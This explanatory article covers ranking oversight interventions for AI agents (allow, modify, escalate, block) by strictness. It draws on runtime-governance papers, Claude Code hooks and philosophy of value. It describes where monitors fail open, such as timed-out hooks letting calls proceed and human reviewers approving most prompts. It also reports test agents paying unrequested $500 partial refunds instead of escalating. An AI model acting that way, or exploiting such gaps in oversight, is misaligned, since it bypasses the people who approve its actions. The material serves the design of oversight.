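# Ranking AI Oversight Interventions by Strictness When Some Cannot Be Compared

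## What oversight interventions are and what "stricter" can mean

An oversight intervention is what supervising software does with one action that an AI agent proposes. The software can let the action run, change it, hold it until a person decides, or refuse it. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as querying a database, sending an email, or making a payment. Companies whose agents can take such actions often use supervising software to check them before they take effect.

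Many systems rank these responses on one scale from mild to strict, and their operators then call a new set of rules "stricter" or "looser" than the old one. That works as long as one response in every pair is stricter than the other. But sometimes neither is, as can happen when the choice is between changing a refund and holding it for a person to review.

### Where the intervention happens

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a policy engine that intercepts each action an agent proposes before the underlying call goes out. The engine applies the organisation's rules to the proposal and to what the agent has already done in the task, then issues an intervention. The policy is the full set of rules, which assigns an intervention to every action the agent might propose. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a weaker setup in which the engine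 only reads logs after the agent has acted, so it can flag a bad payment but cannot stop it.

Timing matters because agents already do things that are hard to undo. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) lists refunds, cloud infrastructure changes and expense approvals among the actions agents initiate today, and argues for a mandatory boundary between an agent's reasoning and the execution of what it proposes. In this design, the component that carries out actions accepts only a signed permit tied to one exact action, so a permit for one refund can't be used for another. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result by keeping credentials in a separate connector, away from the agent. The connector must obtain a current allowance from the gate before it calls anything consequential.

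An engine can also intervene at other moments. The specification Microsoft announced for controlling agents has eight interception points, from start-up to shutdown. For a payment, the relevant point is just before the agent calls a tool (an outside function such as a payment service), when the engine has access to the tool's name and arguments and no money has moved.

### The four interventions

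Suppose a customer-service agent at an online shop proposes an $800 refund. If the engine *allows* the action, it runs as proposed and the shop pays $800. If the engine *modifies* the action, a changed version runs at once. For example, the engine might cut the refund to $200. If the engine *escalates* the action, the full $800 refund waits until a person decides. If the engine *blocks* the action, it does not run and the shop pays nothing.

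Products use other words for these. Errico (2026) calls them ALLOW, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DENY in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed open specification for such engines. A modification is a function that turns the proposed action into a different one, and a STEP_UP stops execution until an approval decision arrives. Errico recommends denial when nobody answers in time, so an ignored escalation becomes a block. Kaptein and colleagues use only three outcomes: pass, steer and block. They classify human approval as "steer", along with mild measures such as putting a compliance hint into the agent's context.

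Systems also differ in what the reviewer can do with a held action. Some only let the reviewer approve or reject it. Others, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), let the reviewer edit the action's parameters before approving it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets the reviewer answer an escalation with any intervention the system has, such as allowing the agent to continue with narrower permissions. In the refund example, the reviewer may approve the $800, approve less, or reject the request, but may not pay more than the agent proposed.

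Three further interventions turn up often enough to need a definition:

- *Warn* lets the action proceed while the surrounding software records or displays a warning, as in Microsoft's *agent control specification*.
- *Defer* has two meanings. For Errico it is a temporary stop because the available information is insufficient or contradictory, and an automated check may lift it with no person involved. Fatmi uses the same word for waiting on human approval.
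- *Suspend*, in Nomotic's *Three-Tier Evaluation*, reaches beyond the single action: it halts everything the agent does until a person reinstates it.

### Two scores for one refund

Blocking the $800 refund is clearly stricter than allowing it, but managers may disagree about whether escalating it is stricter than cutting it to $200. A manager who worries about software paying out money unattended will say it is. A manager who worries about how much money can leave the shop will say it isn't, since the full $800 may still be paid out after escalation. They disagree about what "strict" should measure, and writing down both measures is the way to make progress.

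The *unattended maximum* is the most the shop can pay with no person involved, and the *overall maximum* is the most it can pay at all.

| Intervention | Unattended maximum | Overall maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | $800 | $800 |
| Modify | $200 | $200 |
| Escalate | $0 | $800 |
| Block | $0 | $0 |

Both figures are maximums, not forecasts. Escalate gets $800 in the last column because the reviewer might approve the whole refund, however rarely that happens. The unattended maximum can never exceed the overall maximum, because the overall maximum also counts payments that no person looked at.

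One intervention is *stricter* than another if it is at least as restrictive on every stated dimension and more restrictive on at least one, where "more restrictive" means having a lower ceiling. *Looser* is the reverse. Let *u* be the unattended maximum and *t* the overall maximum. Intervention *x* is at least as strict as *y* when *u*(*x*) ≤ *u*(*y*) and *t*(*x*) ≤ *t*(*y*), and stricter when at least one of these inequalities is also strict.

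Four interventions make six pairs, and the rule settles five of them:

| Pair | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modify and allow | (200, 200) and (800, 800) | Modify is stricter |
| Escalate and allow | (0, 800) and (800, 800) | Escalate is stricter |
| Block and allow | (0, 0) and (800, 800) | Block is stricter |
| Block and modify | (0, 0) and (200, 200) | Block is stricter |
| Block and escalate | (0, 0) and (0, 800) | Block is stricter |
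| Modify and escalate | (200, 200) and (0, 800) | Neither is stricter |

In the last row, escalate has the lower unattended maximum and modify has the lower overall maximum. Two items are *incomparable* when each is stricter than the other on some dimension.

The result is shaped like a diamond, with block at the top, allow at the bottom, and modify and escalate side by side between them. Lines run up from allow to both modify and escalate, and from each of those to block, but no line joins modify and escalate. Moving up a line means moving to a stricter intervention.

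The pair also arises outside constructed examples. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, came across it while testing Skilder, their own company's product, in a simulated support desk. An operator asked the agent for an immediate $1,200 refund. The platform capped each refund at $500, and the correct response was to pay nothing and escalate. In 60 trials with six language models, no refund exceeded the cap, but in nine trials the agent paid $500, which nobody had requested. The researchers scored those trials as failures because the customer had not accepted a partial refund. In three more, the agent paid nothing but did not complete the escalation. The remaining 48 trials passed.

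The models in that test chose to issue partial refunds without the engine modifying their requests, but the amounts follow the same pattern. An immediate $500 refund scores (500, 500), and an escalation that a person could approve in full scores (0, 1,200). Lowering the cap to $100 would have shrunk the nine payments, but each would still have gone out without the approval step. Stettler and colleagues point out that the platform would need a different kind of rule to block them, one that checks for a recorded approval or for the customer's acceptance.

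### Total orders, partial orders and ties

A *total order* is a ranking that places one of any two different items above the other. Dollar amounts have a total order because one of any two different amounts is always lower. A *partial order* is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The diamond is a partial order because the rule ranks one intervention above another only when two scales agree. Each column of the table ranks all its amounts, but the two columns disagree about modify and escalate, so the combined ranking leaves that pair unranked.

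A partial order still has to be consistent. If block is at least as strict as modify, and modify is at least as strict as allow, then block must be at least as strict as allow. Two items in different positions also cannot each be at least as strict as the other. Ranking by the two maximums meets both conditions because ordinary comparison of numbers does.

Two interventions are *tied* when they are equally strict. On these two scores, warn ties with allow because both can lead to an unattended payment of $800. Suspend ties with block at (0, 0), even though suspend also stops everything else the agent was doing, because both scores cover only this one refund. Adding a dimension for the agent's other work would make suspend stricter than block. The scores for defer depend on the version. Errico's version can release the full $800 after an automated check, so it scores (800, 800), while Fatmi's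 waits for a person and scores (0, 800), which ties it with escalate.

Incomparable interventions differ from equally strict ones in how they respond to small changes. If two interventions are equally strict, any small tightening of one makes it the stricter. Allow and warn are tied, so if the refund sent with a warning drops by a dollar, warn moves to (799, 799) and becomes stricter than allow. Modify, at (200, 200), and escalate, at (0, 800), are incomparable, and they remain so if a dollar comes off the modified refund, giving (199, 199), or off the reviewer's authority, giving (0, 799). Escalate becomes stricter than modify once the reviewer may approve no more than $200. Modify becomes stricter than escalate only when it pays nothing, which makes it a block.

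Putting modify and escalate on the same level of a scale would lead to a contradiction. A modification that pays $300 is also incomparable with escalate, so by the same reasoning it would belong on that level too. The $200 and $300 modifications would then count as equally strict, although the $200 one pays out less on both scores.

### The two consistent full rankings

Software that needs a single scale has to put one of the two middle interventions above the other. A *consistent full ranking* is a total order that keeps every ranking of the partial order and settles the open pairs one way or the other (mathematicians call it a linear extension). Four items can stand in line in 24 different ways. Allow is looser than everything else and must come first, and block is stricter than everything else and must come last. Only the middle is free, which leaves exactly two, here from mildest to strictest:

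- allow, modify, escalate, block
- allow, escalate, modify, block

We can also rank larger collections of interventions by repeatedly taking one that has nothing looser left in the pool and writing it next in the list. Such an intervention always exists until the pool is empty, so every finite partial order has at least one consistent full ranking. If two interventions are incomparable, there are at least two such rankings, because some ranking puts the pair in one order and another reverses it. The comparisons shared by all consistent full rankings are exactly those in the partial order. For the refund, these are the five settled pairs.

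Each of the two lists gives priority to one of the scores. Ranking by the unattended maximum, and using the overall maximum only to break the tie between escalate and block (both at $0), puts escalate above modify. Ranking by the overall maximum, and using the unattended maximum only to break the tie between allow and escalate (both at $800), puts modify above escalate. Neither list is wrong, but choosing between them requires judging which maximum matters more, which the table of scores does not show.

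Whether modify or escalate loses less money on a fraudulent refund request depends on how often reviewers are fooled. Modify loses $200 for certain. If reviewers approve a share *p* of fraudulent requests in full and reject the rest, escalate loses 800*p* dollars on average, which is below $200 only when *p* is less than one in four. A careful review desk will easily stay below that rate, but a hurried one may not. Errico warns that people who face too many requests start approving them routinely, and Kaptein and colleagues ask whether a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time is doing more than rubber-stamping. An honest customer ends up $600 short under modify, while escalate may pay in full, but later. The two ceilings capture none of this, and a third or fourth score could capture some of it. But adding scores cannot make the two interventions comparable, because the ceilings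 already rank them in opposite orders.

### What the ranking is for

The order of the two middle interventions matters because both software and people use the ranking. Software uses it to combine checks that return different interventions for the same action. *MAS-Guard* (2026) applies the most restrictive one on a fixed list, and *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) does much the same with a five-step scale on which changed actions rank below escalated ones. People use the ranking to compare policies, such as when a security team must determine whether a vendor's default rules are at least as strict as its own. They also use it to report changes, often after a *replay*, which means running a new policy over logged past actions to see which interventions would have differed.

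Suppose the shop changes its rules so that refunds of this kind, which the engine used to cut to $200, now go to a person. A report will count each of these refunds as a tightening if it uses the list that ends "modify, escalate, block", but as a loosening if it uses the list that ends "escalate, modify, block".

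## Recording what each intervention does before ranking it

Before the shop picks one of those lists, it should write down what each intervention does to a refund. A label such as "modify" is too vague to rank by, because its meaning can vary between products and even within one. An *effects record* replaces the label with answers to eight questions: does anything run, in what form, who decides, how long is the delay, what happens on a timeout, who sees the data, can anyone undo the effect, and how does the intervention affect the agent's later actions?

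### The eight fields

It is usually easy to tell whether anything runs, but recording the form it runs in takes more care because the name of a change may describe it badly. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, an example policy looks for tracking tokens in outgoing emails, and its stated reason for acting is to redact the token. The policy actually replaces the whole body of the email with one fixed sentence and a redaction mark. The test email contains only that sentence and a token, so the result looks right, but a three-paragraph email containing a token would lose all three paragraphs. The record should therefore describe the action as it will run.

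The entry for who decides should also state which version of the action that person or program saw. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach *hooks*, checks that run at set moments, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can rewrite the call's input. If the hook also returns "allow", the rewritten call usually runs without a prompt. If it returns "ask", the user sees the rewritten call and decides whether to approve it. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions so that the user gets fewer prompts, a hook may change a call after the review. Claude Code can then deny the changed call because the classifier reviewed the original.

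Delay and timeout often involve two waits, one for the automated check and one for the person. A Claude Code hook that runs a command times out after 600 seconds by default. If a check before a tool call times out, Claude Code discards its output and the call continues through the normal permission rules, so the stalled check doesn't block the call unless the user has set it to block on failure. The wait for a person may have no time limit. A hook can return "defer", which pauses the agent until an outside program supplies an answer, although Claude Code deletes the saved session after 30 days by default. Microsoft's control specification has the opposite default, so an error in the policy engine produces a denial, and an escalation must end in a block if there is no approval service to receive it.

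Escalating a request exposes its data to someone else, since a reviewer has to read it. Blocking doesn't always keep data private either. When a Claude Code hook blocks a user's prompt, the model never receives it, but by default the block message repeats the text and Claude Code saves that message to disk. Similarly, when a hook redacts a tool's output, the model gets the redacted version, but any telemetry has already captured the original.

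Whether anyone can undo the effect depends mostly on the action. The shop can refund a customer another $600 tomorrow, but it may never recover $800 that it has already sent. AgentBound, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), relies on a contract for the site where the action would take effect. The contract declares whether an action is reversible and how risky and visible it is.

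The field for later actions is easy to forget because the effects appear only at the agent's next proposal. Nomotic keeps a trust score for each agent. An allowed action raises the score by 0.01, a successful completion adds 0.005, and a denial lowers it by 0.05. In one of Nomotic's two procedures for ambiguous actions, the engine escalates when trust is below 0.4, unless the operator's own code has already decided the case. An agent that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.35 after three denials, and its ambiguous actions then go to a person. The agent needs four allowed and completed actions to make up for one denial.

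### One label can cover several effects

Nomotic's MODIFY lets an action go ahead with "reduced scope and/or confirmation required", so it can occupy three different positions in the ranking. Suppose the shop applies it to the $800 refund, either limiting the refund to $200, requiring a staff member's confirmation, or both. Reduced scope alone scores (200, 200) on the unattended and overall maximums, the same as modify. Confirmation alone scores (0, 800), the same as escalate. Both together score (0, 200), which is stricter than either. Nomotic's engine requires both when a heavily weighted check scores badly on an otherwise undecided action. In Nomotic's *Governance Zones*, the verdict comes with a separate list of what must change, which anyone comparing policies also needs.

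SUSPEND differs from DENY in the last field because it also stops the agent's other work. Nomotic suspends an agent after several serious violations in a row, or when the agent crosses thresholds that the operator has set. If the refund agent also answers delivery questions, suspending it makes customers with those questions wait too.

The effect can also depend on where the software runs. In Claude Code, "ask" normally prompts the user to decide on a call. In an unattended run where nobody can answer, Claude Code denies the call instead. In auto mode, the tool that a subagent (a helper agent) uses to hand in its report runs without a prompt, even under "ask". So "ask" can escalate, block or allow a call, and readers can't tell which from the setting alone.

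### Keeping the change apart from the decision

Labels cause less trouble when a system stores the change separately from the decision. Kaul and colleagues give each judgment four parts:

*J* = (verdict, constraints, obligations, provenance)

The verdict is permit, review or deny. Constraints are limits on the action, such as a maximum amount. Obligations are required steps, such as human approval or the redaction of personal data. Provenance identifies the version of the policy behind the judgment. A refund capped at $200, with the customer's name removed and a manager's approval, needs no new label. The cap is a constraint, and the redaction and approval are obligations.

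The structure still leaves gaps. AgentBound runs an action only if the final decision is permit and every obligation is met. But in a sample receipt for an agent trying to launch an advertising campaign, the final decision is review and the obligation is human approval. Read literally, the rule would block the campaign even after a person approved it. Approval presumably changes the decision to permit, but the four parts have no obvious place for that step, or for what happens if the approver never answers. Kaul and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

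When Microsoft announced its specification for controlling agents, a policy could return allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the host (the software running the agent) applied redaction as a separate effect. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the version now in the company's governance toolkit, drops the separate effects and adds a fifth decision, *transform*. The host now gets one instruction, which is simpler to carry out and log. But each verdict contains only one decision, and none of the five means redacting an email and then asking a person about it.

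In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call returns its decision (allow, deny, ask or defer) in one field and any rewritten input in another. A hook can combine a rewrite with "allow" or "ask", but Claude Code ignores the rewrite if the hook returns "defer". The new input replaces the old one completely, so a hook meant to change only the amount of a refund must copy every other detail. A record for this system needs both the decision and the full rewritten input.

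### Ranking two modifications by containment

Two modifications to an action can sometimes be ranked by *containment*. The first is stricter if the second could let through everything the first could, and something more. For example, a $100 cap on refunds is stricter than a $200 cap, because the $200 cap lets through every refund that the $100 cap does, as well as larger ones up to $200.

The $200 cap is incomparable with a rule that removes the customer's name from the request to the payment service but leaves the amount unchanged, because each modification's list has something that the other lacks. The cap allows a $150 refund with the name attached, which the redaction rule prevents, while the redaction rule allows an $800 refund without the name, which the cap prevents. Applying both modifications is stricter than applying either one alone.

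The comparison works for caps because a cap allows every amount up to its limit. "Pay exactly $100" and "pay exactly $200" each allow only one amount, so neither list of allowed amounts contains the other. Ranking them means treating both as caps, which assumes that the shop cares only about paying too much, but a customer who is owed $200 may care about being paid too little.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, use containment to decide whether a user's earlier permission covers an agent's new tool call. Their program, ConLeash, reduces each call to four labels: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete, execute code or start a process). Each label has its own order:

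- *Locations* run from an exact file to its parent folder to the whole local disk, and separately from the internal network to the external one. The agent's own context, meaning the text it is working with, stands apart from both.
- *Sensitivity* and *effects* are sets, so permission to read and write contains permission to read.

A permission covers a call only if it contains the call on all four labels. Permission to read one folder is contained in permission to read and write anywhere on the disk, as long as the other labels match. But permission to read anywhere on the disk is incomparable with permission to read and write in one folder, because the first covers more places and the second covers more effects.

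On 984 test traces, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through automatically and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Its comparison step follows fixed rules, but a language model proposes the labels, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong ranking. The labels can also be too coarse. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user approves reading two different program files and both permissions get the same four labels, so matching records don't prove that two interventions are the same.

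A record can also fail by leaving out which dimension a limit applies to. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL*, found this problem in the Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for stating how others may use digital material. In their example, the Bavarian State Library offers a 3D scan of a manuscript with maximum sizes of 1920, 1080 and 50. The French National Library asks for sizes of 2400 and 800. The standard has one field, "absolute size", for all five numbers, so software cannot match each request to the right limit.

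Mustafa and colleagues split the field into width, height and depth and compare one axis at a time:

| Axis | Offer | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | At most 1920 | 2400 | Conflict |
| Height | At most 1080 | 800 | Compatible |
| Depth | At most 50 | Not stated | Unknown |

They test whether an offer and a request overlap. A strictness ranking has to test whether one set of limits lies inside another, but the same split works for both tests. If the Bavarian library lowered its width limit to 1500 and kept its other two limits unchanged, the new offer would lie inside the old one on every axis, so it would be stricter.

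As with the depth row, a blank in the effects record means that nobody has stated the answer, so treating it as "no limit" or "no effect" is a guess. Comparing axis by axis also loses rules that link two axes, such as a limit on the ratio of width to height. If the shop had a rule that removed the customer's name only from refunds above $100, recording each axis separately would give loosest values of $800 and "name visible", the same as without the rule.

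### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

Computer scientists studied interventions of this kind long before language-model agents existed. Fred Schneider described monitors that can only halt a program. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) explains that these can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that something bad never happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, later analysed monitors that watch a program's sequence of actions and change it when it departs from a policy. An *edit automaton* can also suppress one action and let the program carry on, or insert an action the program never proposed. The journal version, *Edit automata* (2005), includes policies that one kind of monitor can enforce and another cannot.

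The refund interventions translate easily into these terms. Blocking suppresses the refund. Modifying suppresses it and immediately inserts a smaller one. Escalating suppresses it and inserts it later if a person approves. Suspending the agent is closest to halting the program.

"Modify" is not always stricter than "allow", because a modification can insert a new action. A cap or a redaction leaves less of the original action, but if the engine replaces the $800 refund with $300 of store credit, the customer receives something the agent never proposed. The two are incomparable unless the shop decides what credit is worth in cash.

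Safety sometimes requires inserting an action. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a monitor for the computers that run industrial machinery. After a violation, the monitor suppresses the controller's remaining actions in that cycle and inserts a safe sequence before the cycle ends. Sending nothing could itself be dangerous for a machine that needs a command in every cycle.

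Ligatti and colleagues also introduced two tests for a monitor. It is *sound* if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and *transparent* if it leaves behaviour that already obeyed the policy essentially unchanged. Blocking every refund would be sound under a policy against fraudulent payments but not transparent, because honest customers would lose their refunds. A ranking by strictness alone would still put this intervention at the top.

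### The record for the $800 refund

The four labels leave out some facts that the shop needs to fill in the record. We assume that reviewers have 24 hours to answer, that the $200 limit covers all refunds on the same order, that the shop cannot recover money once it has paid, and that the engine blocks the refund if its own check fails.

| Field | Allow | Modify | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
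| Does anything run? | Yes | Yes | Only if a reviewer approves | No |
| In what form? | $800 refund | $200 refund | Refund of up to $800 | None |
| Who decides? | Engine | Engine | Reviewer, who sees the $800 request | Engine |
| How long is the delay? | Under a second | Under a second | Up to 24 hours | Under a second |
| What happens if nobody answers? | No answer needed | No answer needed | Engine blocks the refund | No answer needed |
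| Who receives the customer's data? | Payment service | Payment service | Reviewer, then payment service if approved | Engine's log only |
| Can the shop undo it? | No | Not the $200, but it can pay $600 more | Only before payment | Yes, by paying later |
| What follows for later actions? | No change | No more automatic refunds on this order | Other refunds on this order wait | Agent may propose another refund |

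The most common mistake is to leave out the timeout rule, and in this example it decides whether escalate and modify are comparable at all. Modify scores (200, 200) throughout, but the scores for escalate depend on what the engine does after 24 hours without an answer:

| After 24 hours | Scores for escalate | Compared with modify |
|---|---|---|
| Engine blocks the refund | (0, 800) | Incomparable |
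| Engine pays $200 | (200, 800) | Modify is stricter |
| Engine pays $800 | (800, 800) | Modify is stricter |

The last two versions are looser because money can leave the shop without anyone checking the request. If the log contains only "escalate", all three look the same.

Another mistake is to record a limit on one action as if it limited the whole task. If the shop had applied its $200 cap to each request, the agent could have sent four $200 refunds and paid out the full $800 unattended. The record should state whether the cap applies per request, per order or per day.

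People also copy the record from the policy file instead of watching what the software does. A policy engine can return a denial, but the host has to enforce it. It's safer to send a test refund through each intervention, leave one escalation unanswered, and make the check fail once. Microsoft's email tutorial includes a failure test of this kind, in which the user points the configuration at a nonexistent field and reruns the program. The engine should then deny the call.

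## Deciding whether two interventions can be ranked

Once the shop has a record of what each intervention does, it can check whether a vendor's ranking fits its own refunds. It should first find out what the vendor uses the ranking for, because an order that settles disagreements between checks well may not measure strictness.

### The rankings in use

*MAS-Guard* ranks its four interventions, from strictest to mildest, as block, confirmation, reflection and allow. Confirmation pauses an action until the user approves it. Reflection gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, but doesn't stop the action. Each safeguard reports only whether it found a violation and why, and the developer's settings turn that report into an intervention. When several safeguards flag the same action, the strictest of the resulting interventions applies, so the system doesn't need another language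 model to choose between them.

When several Claude Code hooks return different decisions on a tool call, the order of priority is deny, defer, ask, allow, according to Anthropic. This is close to a ranking by strictness, but "defer" may come before "ask" for another reason. Both hold the call until an answer arrives, from the user under "ask" and through an outside program under "defer". When that program resumes the session, Claude Code runs the hooks on the same call again, so a hook that returned "ask" the first time can return it again. That alone is a good reason to put "defer" first. "Defer" could even be less strict than "ask", since an outside program that answers automatically would release the full $800 with no person involved.

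Fatmi has three outcomes: permit, defer (wait for a person) and deny. In a sample trace, the engine defers an email, and a replay under a tighter policy denies it, which fits the order deny, defer, permit from strictest to least strict. But the replay also produces a denial when the state (the stored facts the engine consults) changes. So a log in which "defer" becomes "deny" does not by itself show that anyone tightened the policy.

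None of these three orders includes modify, and a rewrite by a Claude Code hook has no rank.

### Adding modify to a chain

A *chain* is a set of interventions in which every pair can be compared. On the refund scores, allow (800, 800), escalate (0, 800) and block (0, 0) form a chain, because each step lowers one score and leaves the other unchanged. Escalating stops the shop from paying without a person's approval, and blocking stops it from paying at all. A system that offers only these three can use a single scale without settling any open question. The interventions in *MAS-Guard* also form a chain, provided the shop's own staff give the confirmation. Reflection then ties with allow, since the agent may still send the $800.

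Modify (200, 200) lowers both scores part of the way. It lies between allow and block, so those three also form a chain. Ranking becomes difficult when a product offers both modify and escalate, as with the five-step scale in *One Gate Is Not Enough*. Anyone checking a vendor's scale can first look for one intervention that limits an action and runs it now, and another that holds the whole action for later. If the scale contains both, the vendor has chosen which matters more and should be able to explain that choice.

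### Test 1: dominance

One intervention *dominates* another if it is at least as strict in every field that counts and stricter in at least one. This is the rule from the two refund scores, extended to the effects record. To apply it, the shop has to:

1. State the purpose of the ranking, such as limiting losses from fraudulent refunds.
2. Choose the fields that bear on that purpose, and write down which answers count as stricter.
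3. Compare the two interventions field by field.

| What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|
| The same answer in every field | Tied |
| One is at least as strict everywhere and stricter somewhere | That one is stricter |
| Each is stricter in some field | Incomparable |
| No conflict so far, but a field is blank | Unknown |

A blank field matters only while the other fields agree. If each intervention is stricter than the other on at least one field, the two are incomparable whatever the blank turns out to contain. The two payment limits are enough to make modify and escalate incomparable, because each intervention is stricter on one of them.

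The second step takes the most thought. In the shop's record, an escalated refund can wait 24 hours, while the other three interventions take under a second. If a longer wait counts as stricter, escalate is stricter than block in that field, and even those two can no longer be ranked. A shop can leave the wait out of the comparison if it cares only about fraud, but not if it cares about customers who need their money today.

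Every comparison needs what the philosopher Ruth Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 volume of essays, calls a "covering value", the respect in which one thing is better than another. *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, also by Chang, gives the example of a stick and a billiard ball. The stick can't simply be greater than the ball, because it has to be greater in length, mass or some other respect. Likewise, when someone says that escalating is stricter than modifying, the claim is incomplete until they say in what respect it is stricter.

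When a field contains answers that cannot be compared, requiring one intervention to be "at least as strict in every field" as another avoids cycles. Requiring it to be "not looser in any field" can produce a cycle, in which each intervention ranks as stricter than the next and the last ranks as stricter than the first. The philosopher Hedden identifies the same problem with some versions of the Pareto principle, the rule in ethics that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. He shows that replacing "at least as good" with "not worse", as some writers do, ranks some outcomes in a cycle.

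The same thing can happen with interventions. Suppose an agent wants to email three reports, and the engine can cut a report to one page, cut it to two pages, or send all of it with the names removed. One page is stricter than two. Removing the names is incomparable with either cut, because it reveals the later pages but hides the names. Now compare three interventions:

| Intervention | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
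|---|---|---|---|
| A | One page | Names removed | Two pages |
| B | Two pages | One page | Names removed |
| C | Names removed | Two pages | One page |

A is stricter than B on report 1. Their answers on the other two reports are incomparable, so A isn't looser on either. Under the "not looser" wording, A is therefore stricter than B overall. By the same reasoning, B is stricter than C because of report 2, and C is stricter than A because of report 3. Under the correct wording, no two of them can be ranked.

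Dominance sometimes fails to rank interventions that seem comparable. If the shop lowers its cap to $1, modify scores (1, 1) and is still incomparable with escalate at (0, 800) under dominance, although few managers would hesitate to call the $1 cap stricter. Chang uses lopsided comparisons like this, between a "notable" example of one thing and a "nominal" example of another, to show that two items can be comparable overall even when each is better in some respect.

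The shop can deal with lopsided cases by agreeing on a range of weights. Let each dollar of the unattended maximum count *w* times as much as a dollar of the overall maximum, with a lower total being stricter. A cap of *c* dollars then scores (*w* + 1)*c*, and escalate scores 800. Suppose the managers can agree only that *w* is somewhere between 1 and 7:

- Caps below $100 come out stricter than escalate for every weight in the range.
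- Caps above $400 come out looser for every weight in the range.
- Caps between $100 and $400 depend on the weight. The $200 cap is stricter than escalate when *w* is below 3 and looser when it is above 3.

This settles the easy cases but not the $200 cap. The weights are a judgement about what matters, so anyone who publishes the ranking should also publish the range.

### Test 2: a small improvement

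People who can't say which of two interventions is stricter often call them equal. The small-improvement test checks whether they are. It comes from the philosophy of value, where the best-known example is Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the reasoning. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So they aren't equally good. Chang credits arguments of this type to Raz, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Ronald de Sousa (*The Good and the True*, 1974). In Chang's version, the clarinetist's salary goes up by ten dollars.

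For the refund, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neither the $200 cap nor escalation is stricter than the other.
2. A $190 cap is stricter than a $200 cap.
3. The $190 cap is not stricter than escalation.
4. Therefore, the $200 cap and escalation are not tied.

The conclusion follows because anything stricter than one of two tied interventions must also be stricter than the other. The third premise holds because the shop can still pay $190 without anyone checking.

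The test adds little when the interventions have written scores, because tied interventions have the same scores. It's more useful when a team ranks interventions by judgement. The team can ask its managers which of two interventions is stricter, then lower the cap by $10 and ask again. A manager who switches from "neither" to modify was treating the two as tied or nearly so, while a manager who says "neither" both times was not.

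That second answer doesn't prove incomparability, because uncertainty can also produce it. According to Chang, the philosopher Donald Regan objected that in difficult comparisons people are entitled to say only that they are uncertain. In the refund example, suppose the question is which intervention loses less money on fraudulent requests. Lowering the cap to $190 moves the approval rate at which the two lose the same amount from 25% to 23.75%. A manager who knows only that the approval rate is between 10% and 40% can't tell which loses less at either cap, even though one of them does. The shop needs to audit a sample of past decisions to find out.

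Chang replies to Regan with the example of a hiring committee comparing a metaphysician with a moral philosopher. After reading their work and consulting widely, the committee may have good evidence that neither is more talented, which is different from not knowing who is. The shop's reply is simpler because it sets both maximums itself and so has nothing left to discover about them.

Vagueness can also make the answer "neither" both times. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't distinguish true incomparability from unclear boundaries in terms such as "better than". "Stricter" has the same problem in any policy document that doesn't define it. A team that gets "neither" twice should therefore check whether its managers share a definition and whether they are missing a relevant fact. If the answer is still "neither" after both checks, the team has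 to decide which dimension matters more.

Philosophers also disagree about what to call the cases that remain. Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. One reason is that the small-improvement test works even on two nearly identical people, such as a philosopher called Eunice and another who is slightly more proficient technically but writes slightly less clearly. A small improvement to Eunice need not make her better than the other philosopher, yet it would be odd to say that two such similar people can't be compared. Boot rejects this fourth relation and defends Raz's view that the small-improvement argument reveals incomparability. The dispute changes little for anyone building a scale, because both sides agree that the items aren't equally good and so can't be put on the same step.

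### How strict escalation is depends on the reviewer

The effect of escalation depends on how often reviewers approve the refund, which can't be inferred from the $800 ceiling. If reviewers approve nearly everything, escalating is almost the same as allowing the refund after a delay. It amounts to a block if nobody answers and the engine rejects the refund after 24 hours.

Coding agents provide some measurements. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. When the agent instead presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them. Applied to the $800 refund, those rates would give very different results:

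| Share of refunds that reviewers approve | Average payment under escalate |
|---|---|
| 97%, as for permission prompts | $776 |
| 61%, as for plans | $488 |
| 25% | $200, the same as modify |
| 0%, because every request times out | $0 |

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most of the commands they approve are probably harmless. Measuring carelessness requires inserting a request that reviewers should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

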